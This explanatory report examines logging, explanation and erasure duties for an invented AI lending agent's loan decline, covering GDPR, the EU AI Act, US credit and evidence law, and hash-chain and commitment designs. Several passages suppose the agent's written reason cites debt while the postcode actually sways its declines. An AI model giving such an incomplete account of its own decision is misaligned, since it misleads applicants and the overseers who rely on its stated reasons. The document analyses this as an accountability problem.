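VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German testing and standards organisation, indicates that the required log contents are mostly what an engineer needs after a malfunction, such as error codes, the failed operation, retries and recovery steps, along with timestamps and component identifiers. The summary doesn't mention rejected options or a model's reasons. It also describes governance rules for who may read, write or delete logs, so the draft doesn't assume that logs are append-only. The final text may differ, but a log that follows this draft could record every crash of the lender's agent and still be of little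 use to the applicant.

### The GDPR's right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to A-17. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A lender may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and lawyers disagreed for years about how much that covered.

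The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had judged her not creditworthy enough, using an automated assessment. When she asked how the assessment was made, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing, which appeared to contradict the refusal.

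The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The agency also couldn't refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it was too complex. If the agency had really produced two different results, it would have to explain the difference.

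For profiling of this kind, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Replaying the decision with one fact changed shows this. The Court said a national court could accept such an explanation, but did not require it.

The Vienna court that referred the case had wanted the agency to disclose more. Its appointed expert thought the agency should disclose the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK verify this, the agency would also have had to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court feared that a company could give false information if there was no way to check it. The Court of Justice did not adopt this list of disclosures. It confirmed that people can obtain their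 own data to check its accuracy, but it set no general test for whether an explanation is true.

Companies can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming a trade secret. A lender that believes an explanation would reveal one, or would reveal other people's data, has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian rule that normally denied applicants access to trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR.

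### Testing the entry for A-17

The lender might first argue that Article 22 doesn't apply, since officer 08 confirmed the decline. The log weakens that argument because it shows that the confirmation came nine seconds after the agent's decision. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require human involvement to be meaningful and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. Such a quick confirmation looks more like a token gesture, though the lender could try to show that the officer had studied the file beforehand.

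The Court has also read "automated decision" broadly. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a note by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, the Court held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision where another company "draws strongly" on it to decide on a contract. An officer who confirms whatever the agent proposes relies on that proposal at least as heavily.

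If Article 22 applies, the entry falls well short:

| What the ruling calls for | What the entry for A-17 offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the lender used | Income, debt payments, time in job, postcode | The bank statements, of which the entry holds only a hash |
| The procedure and principles actually applied | Debt payments of 42%, above the 40% threshold in Rule 7 | Why the agent declined when Rule 7 also allowed a referral, and whether the debt share influenced it |
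| Possibly, how different data would have changed the result | Nothing | Reruns with one fact changed |
| A concise, intelligible form | One clear sentence | Nothing, if the sentence is accurate |

The written reason is short and clear enough for a loan officer to paste into a letter, but clarity is the easiest requirement to meet. The applicant also has a right to an explanation of what the lender actually applied, and experiments on models' stated reasons give little ground for assuming that this sentence qualifies. In the invented figures from the reruns, the agent declined this application 70% of the time with the real postcode and 45% with a northern one. A letter that mentioned only the debt share would omit a factor shown to affect the outcome.

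A better letter would list the data the agent used and give both percentages. An applicant could understand that and use it to contest the decision. The letter would also come close to an admission, so a lender that expects such a result has a reason not to run the test. The ruling doesn't require lenders to rerun anything, but without some such test, it's hard to see how a lender that uses a language model could know which principles the model had applied.

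The agent's randomness makes this harder. The Court wrote about data that "would have led to a different result", which suits a scoring formula that always gives the same answer for the same person. For A-17, a different postcode would only change the probability of each result, and the Court did not address decisions that depend partly on a random draw.

If the officer really had made the decision, the applicant would look to Article 86 of the AI Act instead. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people have a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements if the deployer based the decision on a high-risk system's output and the person believes it harmed them. The right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, which is why an academic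 commentary from AlgoSoc describes it as standing in the shadow of the GDPR.

Timing is also a problem. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* page gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 as an exception. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, and older systems are exempt from everything in the Act except its bans on certain practices. On a plain reading, the applicant for A-17 can't use Article 86 against a private lender. If the officer's review was genuine, that may leave a gap between the two laws.

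The GDPR may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package as the AI Act amendments, and that the European Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the GDPR changes when the AI Act amendments passed.

### Specific reasons in US credit law

If the lender were American, it would have to give reasons even if nobody asked it to explain its system. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses consumer credit must normally notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The duty is the same whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender can't just write that the applicant failed its internal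 standards or scored too low.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires the stated reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually considered and to include every factor that was a principal reason. For A-17, a US lender might write "excessive obligations in relation to income", one of the reasons on the regulator's sample form. If the postcode was a principal reason and the debt share was not, that notice would break the rule even though the arithmetic is right.

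US law requires less than the GDPR in one respect, because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying that seven months was too short. Regulation B also requires lenders to keep a consumer's application, the information they used to evaluate it and the statement of reasons, generally for 25 months, which is about four times the AI Act's minimum.

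The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, has applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In the first, from 2022, the Bureau rejects the defence that a model is too opaque for the lender to identify its reasons. It also warns that methods which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, so the lender has to be able to validate them. In the second, from 2023, it tells lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the sample form if it isn't the real one. Circulars are guidance, and the Bureau can withdraw them without changing the duty to give specific and accurate reasons, which comes from the statute and the regulation. The Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should confirm that a circular is still in force before citing it.

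### An authentic record can be false

If the dispute over A-17 reached a court, the lender would have to authenticate the log entry, which means showing that it is what the lender says it is. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the lender needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the record is genuine. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify in writing that an electronic process produced a record, or that a copy has the same hash as the original. The lender therefore often needs no witness for this step, and a well-kept hash chain makes it easier.

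The committee that drafted the 2017 rules noted that such a certificate establishes only authenticity. The applicant could accept every hash in the log and still use a bank letter to prove that the €1,050 debt figure included a loan paid off in August.

The rule against hearsay restricts the use of statements made outside court, but it is of limited help here because it covers only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had automatically placed on a map was not hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The court left concerns about machine error to the rules on authentication. On that reasoning, the agent's sentence about debt payments wouldn't be hearsay either, and the applicant couldn't cross-examine the agent.

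The British Post Office cases are the best-known example of courts trusting a computer's records too readily. From 1999, the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon often showed cash shortfalls. The Post Office demanded repayment from the people who ran the branches and prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office itself.

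In December 2019, the High Court found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts without the person running the branch knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021 because the Post Office had not properly investigated Horizon's reliability or disclosed what it knew. In 2024, Parliament passed a law overturning most of the remaining convictions.

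Many of the disputed figures were authentic, in that Horizon had produced them and the prosecution presented them unaltered. A hash chain would have preserved both false and true shortfalls. The defendants needed the underlying data and Fujitsu's records of known faults. In a number of cases, the Post Office had not even obtained the detailed transaction data that Fujitsu held.

Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that it was burdensome and served little purpose. Courts then applied an older presumption that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant therefore had to produce some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove there was none, even though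 the prosecution held most of that evidence.

The Ministry of Justice opened a review of the presumption in January 2025 with a call for evidence that ran until April. The ministry asked how criminal courts should treat software-generated evidence, and proposed excluding routine material such as text messages, digital photographs and breathalyser readings. The call for evidence did not itself change the presumption.

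Even a reformed presumption might not help with a dispute like A-17, which would normally be a civil matter anyway. Experts could identify Horizon's faults because everyone agreed on what correct accounts would look like. The lender's agent may have no fault in that sense. It could run exactly as its developers intended, decline the same application in 70% of runs, and be influenced by the postcode throughout. A finding that the computer was working properly would therefore not address the applicant's complaint.

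In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires an expert's opinion to rest on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party can avoid that test by submitting a machine's output without an expert. Judges have considered a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the same requirements to machine-generated evidence that would require an expert if a person gave it. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

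The federal judiciary published proposed Rule 707 for comment from August 2025 to February 2026. To become law, the rule needs approval from two committees, then from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court. It then goes to Congress, which can block it. Even without delays, it could not take effect before December 2027. One objection is that the rule might encourage parties to offer a machine's conclusions without an expert the other side could question.

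For A-17, the timestamp and the officer's click would probably fall outside Rule 707 because reporting them takes no expertise. The agent's judgment that the applicant was a poor risk is more like an expert opinion. If a US lender offered that judgment as proof that the applicant was likely to default, the lender would have to show that the agent assesses such risks reliably. The applicant could respond that in 60 of 200 runs on the same facts, the same agent did not decline.

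## Deleting personal data from an append-only log

Suppose the invented applicant gives up on the loan and asks the lender to delete everything it holds about A-17. The law may require the lender to remove an old log entry, but the lender built its hash chain to reveal any such removal or change. The GDPR also gives reasons to keep such a log, since it requires organisations to protect personal data against unauthorised changes and to be able to show that they comply with the law.

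### Where the GDPR and the log conflict

| Provision | What the lender has to do | Why an append-only log gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(e), storage limitation | Stop keeping data in a form that identifies people once its purpose no longer requires it | Entries have no end date |
| Article 16, rectification | Correct inaccurate data without undue delay | Nobody can edit an old entry |
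| Article 17, erasure | Delete data without undue delay if a ground applies, for example because the lender no longer needs them | Deleting an entry breaks the chain |

Storage limitation applies even if nobody complains. When someone makes a request, the lender normally has a month to respond, or up to three months in complex cases.

Rectification is the easier of the two rights to reconcile with the log. Suppose the €1,050 of monthly debt payments included a loan that the applicant had already paid off. The lender has to correct its customer file. But the log entry accurately records that the agent received €1,050 as the figure on 14 September, and overwriting it would hide the mistake the applicant is complaining about. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly that an exam script with wrong answers is still accurate, because its purpose is to show what the candidate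 knew at the time.

The lender can therefore append a correction. Racioppi's design for agents' permissions handles late approvals this way. If a person approves an action after the system has blocked it, the approval becomes a new entry and the refusal stays. However, someone who opens entry 17 won't see a correction in entry 1,300 unless the lender's software displays the two together.

### How much of the log is personal data

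Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *Nowak*, the Court held that this includes an examiner's comments on an exam script, because information can relate to a person through its content, purpose or effect. The written reason for A-17 is the same kind of comment, and it is personal data even if it is wrong.

Only some rejected options are personal data. The menu of "approve, decline, refer" is the same for everyone, so it reveals nothing about the applicant. If the agent had written "offer a smaller loan, since this job looks insecure", that rejected option would be personal data, as would a recorded 20% chance of referring this applicant. An agent's reasoning can also contain facts that the applicant never stated, such as an illness inferred from pharmacy payments in the bank statements. The GDPR gives health data stricter protection.

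The Court limited what counts as personal data in *YS and Others* (2014), holding that an official's legal analysis of a residence application was not in itself personal data, although the facts about the applicant in it were. On that view, a passage in which the agent only restates Rule 7 isn't personal data, but the next sentence, which applies the rule to a debt share of 42%, is. A chain of thought mixes the two, so the lender would be safest treating all of it as personal data. The entry also contains data about officer 08, such as how quickly the officer confirmed the decline.

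### Legal grounds for keeping an entry

Two of Article 17's exceptions matter most for decision logs. The lender may refuse to erase data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs will be one such obligation once it applies. Anti-money-laundering law imposes another by requiring the firms it covers to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a business relationship ends. The exceptions apply only as far as keeping the data is necessary, so a duty to keep proof of a customer's identity doesn't justify keeping an agent's speculation about the customer's job in the same log.

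The exception for legal claims has similar limits. If the applicant disputes the decline and national law allows three years to sue, the lender has a good argument for keeping A-17 for three years, and longer if a case is under way. But claims expire, so a general worry that somebody might sue can't justify keeping every applicant's bank statements indefinitely.

Under Article 18, an applicant who needs their data for a legal claim can require the lender to keep it, even after the lender has no more use for it. An applicant who is considering a complaint should probably use that right before asking for deletion.

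### The European guidelines on blockchains

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, has addressed the conflict for blockchains. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) dates from 7 July 2026. Its general advice is to keep personal data off the chain. If that isn't possible, the protection depends on the form the data take:

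| What the chain stores | The EDPB's assessment |
|---|---|
| Readable text | Strongly discouraged, with a narrow exception for information that must stay public for the life of the chain |
| Encrypted text | Still personal data. Destroying the key makes it unreadable, unless the key leaked earlier or somebody later breaks the encryption |
| A plain hash | Generally not enough protection on a public blockchain |
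| A hash made with a secret key or a long random salt | Still personal data, but nobody should be able to link it to the original once the secret is gone |
| A perfectly hiding commitment | Useless to everyone once the original data and the random value behind it are gone |

The EDPB prefers a chain that holds only a proof that some data existed, with the data stored elsewhere. It recommends keyed hashes as such a proof in one passage of its guidelines, but in a passage on erasure it advises against recording "hashed data" on a chain at all. That passage may refer only to hashes that somebody could still link to a person, but the text is unclear.

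The EDPB says that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance with GDPR requirements", which rules out the argument blockchain owners sometimes make that they can't delete anything. It accepts that actual deletion may be impracticable, but then expects the organisation to anonymise the data, which usually works only if the designers planned for it. Otherwise, the organisation may have to delete the whole blockchain. The lifetime of the chain isn't automatically an acceptable retention period. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* (2026) reports that the EDPB recommends storing no personal data on a chain that has no technical means of enforcing the right retention period.

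The lender's log most closely resembles a blockchain that one organisation creates and controls for itself, and parts of the guidelines don't apply to that kind of chain. The EDPB doesn't list those parts, but its discussion of who is responsible when many participants run a blockchain has little bearing on the lender, which is responsible for its own log. Other parts depend on GDPR rules that apply to any technology. Under those rules, encrypted and hashed data can still be personal data, the lender's purpose for holding the data determines how long it may keep them, and the lender has to plan for erasure when it designs the log. The EDPB also expects the single owner of a chain to assess whether it needs a blockchain at all.

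If anything, the lender has a weaker excuse for not deleting the data than the users of a public blockchain. Those users would have to persuade every participant to delete a copy, while the lender can delete the file from its own disks. Its only reason not to is that it wants to keep the chain verifiable.

### Objections from the consultation

The EDPB published a draft in April 2025 and invited comments. Esener (2025), in *Answer to the Guideline 02/25 of EDPB*, objected that destroying keys is unrealistic for cryptocurrency wallets, because a private key can't be deleted from the blockchain and only becomes inaccessible if its owner loses it. This may be true of wallets, but the lender would generate and hold the encryption keys for its own log. Esener also argued that ageing encryption threatens all stored data, not just data on blockchains. This is true, but the owner of an ordinary database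 can delete an encrypted file before anyone breaks the encryption, while a public blockchain keeps the file available.

In *Misaligned Frameworks*, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani pointed to the tension between immutable public blockchains and the right to be forgotten, and to the difficulty of assigning responsibility. Other respondents wanted immutability to take precedence over the GDPR, asked for particular cryptographic methods to be approved as fully compliant, or claimed that the guidelines would "ban Bitcoin".

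In its report on the consultation, the EDPB rejected all of these requests. It attributed most critical comments to misunderstandings of the GDPR or to matters outside its remit. It kept its preference for blockchains with controlled membership because it considers responsibility easier to assign there. It did add a reference to zero-knowledge proofs and similar techniques, provided that organisations test them carefully and combine them with other safeguards.

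The law firm Slaughter and May found very few changes from the draft. It criticised the EDPB for not explaining when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous, and for not working out the practical consequences of its view that rectification sometimes requires erasure. The lender would therefore have to decide for itself whether an appended correction is enough for A-17.

### Personal data for one holder and not for another

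Whether a leftover hash is personal data depends partly on who holds it. The leading case is *EDPS v SRB*, which the Court of Justice decided on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which its privacy notice hadn't mentioned. The SRB replaced the names with codes and kept the list that linked codes to people.

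The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions and is separate from the EDPB, found a breach. According to Mondaq's *EDPS v SRB*, the EDPS argued that such comments are always personal data because the SRB could link them to their authors. The Court disagreed that they always are, because coded data may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of identifying anyone. But the Court judged the duty to inform people from the SRB's position at the time of collection, so the SRB should have mentioned Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify the authors.

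Suppose an auditor holds only the 32-byte root for Friday's 1,024 entries, including A-17. The auditor has no realistic way to link the root to the applicant, so the root probably isn't personal data for the auditor. The lender has the application, the customer file and the salt, so the hash of A-17 is personal data for the lender as long as the lender can link it to the applicant. The lender can't avoid an erasure request by arguing that the auditor can't make that link.

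The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), open for comment until 30 October 2026, adopt this approach. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that anonymity therefore depends on the data, who holds them and what that party can realistically do. The definition may also change. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* reports that the EDPB opposed a proposal to write parts of the ruling into the GDPR.

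### Why a bare hash is weak

The simplest design for erasure stores the payload separately and keeps only its hash and a few fields in the chain, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do in the Agent Flight Recorder. The lender can then delete the payload without breaking the chain. According to a plain-language summary of the draft guidelines by the EDPB (2025), once the data are gone, "the proof alone can't be used to identify anyone".

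That is true only if nobody can guess the data. Almost everyone alive was born in the last 100 years, a span of about 36,500 days. If a log contains the plain hash of a birth date, anyone can find the date without reversing the hash function, by hashing every possible date and looking for the match. At a million hashes per second, this takes about 0.04 seconds.

Combining the date with other facts adds little protection. With 10,000 possible postcodes, there are 365 million combinations of date and postcode. The same computer would need about six minutes to try them all, and a graphics card that computes a billion hashes per second would need less than half a second.

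Guessing can also expose people whose data nobody meant to disclose. One of the ten hashes that prove A-17's place in the log covers only entry 18. If that entry consists of a few guessable fields, the applicant for A-17 could work out a stranger's income and debts. Including bank statements in the entry, even in hashed form, would make guessing impractical, but an application without them would lack that protection.

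A salt works like the random key that the lender added to its lending rules before publishing their hash. The software hashes it together with the data:

c = H(s, m)

Here m is the birth date, s is the salt and c is the value in the log. A random 32-byte salt has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so someone without it can't find the birth date by trying all 36,500 dates. Once the lender destroys every copy of s, even someone who knows the applicant's birth date can't check whether it matches c.

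The salt has to be secret. Many password databases store salts next to the hashes, but doing that here would let anyone who can read the log test guesses about an entry's contents. Each entry also needs its own salt. If the whole log shared one, an auditor who received the salt to check A-17 could use it to guess the contents of every other entry.

### Commitments that stay hidden

A salted hash hides the data only as long as nobody finds a weakness in the hash function. The EDPB's "perfectly hiding" commitments don't have this limitation. In the best-known version, published by Torben Pedersen in 1991, the log stores

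C = gᵐ · hʳ

where m is the data, r is a random number, and g and h are public numbers. Because h equals g raised to some power x, the value of C depends only on m + xr, in an arithmetic that starts again from zero at a large prime number.

A small example shows why this hides m. Let the prime be 101 and x be 5, and suppose the lender commits to the debt share of 42 with r = 10. Then m + xr = 42 + 50 = 92. A debt share of 48 with r = 29 gives 48 + 145 = 193, which is also 92 after subtracting 101. Every possible debt share has exactly one r that gives 92. Once the lender has destroyed r, nobody can work out from the 92 which share the lender committed to, even with unlimited computing power.

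In practice the prime is enormous and nobody should know x, so the lender can't calculate the 29 that would let it pass off 42% as 48%. If somebody works out x, perhaps with a large quantum computer, the commitment will no longer be good evidence, but the deleted data will stay hidden. Old encryption has the opposite weakness, because breaking it reveals the data. No commitment scheme can protect both the evidence and the hidden data against unlimited computing power, so a designer has to choose whether advances in codebreaking should put the evidence or people's privacy at risk.

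### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure makes encrypted data unreadable by destroying the key. It is useful when copies of the payload exist on backup tapes or with other companies, because the lender can find and destroy every copy of the key instead of every copy of the payload.

The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each payload with a separate key, so that an auditor who investigates three events gets the keys to those three only. It doesn't generate these keys independently. A standard function called HKDF turns a secret and a label into a key, and always produces the same key from the same inputs:

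- batch key = HKDF(master secret, batch number)
- event key = HKDF(batch key, event number)

Suppose the lender uses this system and deletes the event key for A-17. Anyone with the batch key can recompute the event key, so the deletion achieves nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge this and state that erasure requires destroying the batch key or replacing the way it is protected. If the lender destroys the batch key, it also loses access to the other 99 events in the batch, unless it has first saved their keys separately. Anyone with the master secret can recompute the batch key using the same formulas, so the lender would have to destroy the master secret too, after saving the keys to every other batch.

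The hierarchy has another drawback. If a court forces the operator to hand over a batch key, the recipient can read all 100 events.

A lender that expects erasure requests could give every event an independent random key. At 400 decisions a day and 32 bytes per key, a year's keys would take up less than 5 megabytes, which is easy to store. Alternatively, the lender could derive the keys in a tree, where each key generates the two below it. To erase one event out of 1,024, the lender saves the ten keys that lead to all the other events and destroys those on the path to the erased one. This only works if the backups don't contain a copy of the top key.

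Deleting the key properly still leaves the payload hash in the log. In the Agent Flight Recorder, this is a hash of the readable payload, so that an auditor can check the decrypted text against it. Anyone who can guess the payload can therefore use the hash to confirm the guess, even after the key is deleted. To prevent this, the lender would have to include a random salt in the payload before hashing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues present cryptographic erasure as a practical mechanism but don't claim that it satisfies the GDPR. They say compliance depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining details still point to a person.

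### Expiring segments and editable chains

For routine deletion, the lender can divide its log into monthly segments, each beginning with the final hash of the previous one. When September's retention period ends, the lender deletes that segment but keeps its final hash, so a checker can still verify the log from October onwards. This enforces storage limitation without separate keys, but it can't remove one person's data early.

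An editable chain lets an authorised person change an entry without changing its hash. It uses a chameleon hash, a hash function with a secret that lets its holder find a second text with the same hash. Pedersen's formula works as a chameleon hash for anyone who knows x. In the small example, a person who knows that x is 5 can calculate that 48 needs r = 29, and then replace 42% with 48% without changing C.

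This would let the lender blank out A-17 on request, but it would also let the manager falsify it. Splitting the secret between the lender, an auditor and a regulator would make abuse harder, though the log would then be only as trustworthy as that group. There may be few better options for a public blockchain that already contains readable personal data. A lender designing a new log has little reason to accept the risk, because it can store the payload separately and delete it without being able to rewrite the entry.

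### What remains of A-17

The log entry shown at the start would be hard to erase because it contains the applicant's income, debts and postcode in readable form. Suppose the lender had instead put only an entry number, a time and a salted hash in the chain, kept everything else in an encrypted payload, and anchored the log at 10:40. Suppose it then received a valid erasure request and destroyed the payload, the key and the salt.

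| Question | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Did the lender record something as entry 17 by 10:40? | Yes | Yes |
| Has anyone altered the entry since? | A checker can tell | A checker can tell for the number, time and hash |
| What did the agent decide, and what reason did it write? | The payload shows both | Nobody can tell from the log |
| Would another postcode have changed the odds of a decline? | Reruns can estimate this | The lender can't rerun the decision |
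| Is a document that somebody produces the original? | The hash settles it | Only someone who kept the salt can show that it is |

An applicant who might still complain should therefore obtain the payload, the salt and the membership proof before the lender erases the data. The applicant could then prove what the log had contained, even though the lender no longer could.

The erasure may also be incomplete. If the posting system still lists a refusal letter to a named person under "A-17", the lender can connect the number and time in the log with that person. The remaining entry is still personal data, although it no longer reveals why the agent declined. The lender would have to delete that link as well, or have a separate reason to keep it.

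A lender that can erase payloads can also misuse that power to remove embarrassing ones. To make this visible, it can append an entry for each erasure, giving the number of the erased entry, the date, the legal ground and the person who approved it, but not the applicant's name. An auditor could then notice that the lender had erased most of its disputed refusals and hardly any approvals. The auditor couldn't recover the payloads, but could ask to see the requests that supposedly led to their deletion.

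### When a court forbids deletion

OpenAI faced the reverse conflict in 2025. *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement and wanted to search ChatGPT's answers for copied articles. They argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their chats. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had asked it to delete and data that privacy laws might require it to delete.

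OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI objected to the order, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. The order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts prevented OpenAI from storing their data.

In October, Judge Wang approved an agreement that ended the duty to save new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the case and proposed to search for the relevant ones instead. Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

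For users in the EU, an American preservation order doesn't fall under Article 17's exception for legal obligations, which covers only EU law and the law of its member states. The exception for legal claims doesn't specify where the court has to be, so a company in OpenAI's position could rely on it. The company would still have to show that keeping each category of data was necessary, which is difficult when the order covers nearly everything.

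A log that deletes data automatically therefore needs a way to stop deleting it. In a US federal court, if the lender had let A-17 expire after it should have expected a lawsuit, the judge could order measures to make up for the loss. If the lender had meant to deprive the applicant of the evidence, the judge could tell the jury to presume that the record was unfavourable to the lender.

The Merkle tree lets the lender limit a hold to one entry. The lender can keep the payload, key and salt for A-17, along with the ten hashes that prove its place in the log, and let the other 1,023 entries expire on schedule. This is enough if the dispute is only about one applicant's debt figure. An applicant who alleges that the lender treats a whole neighbourhood worse will need other people's records for comparison, and a court may order the lender to keep those too.
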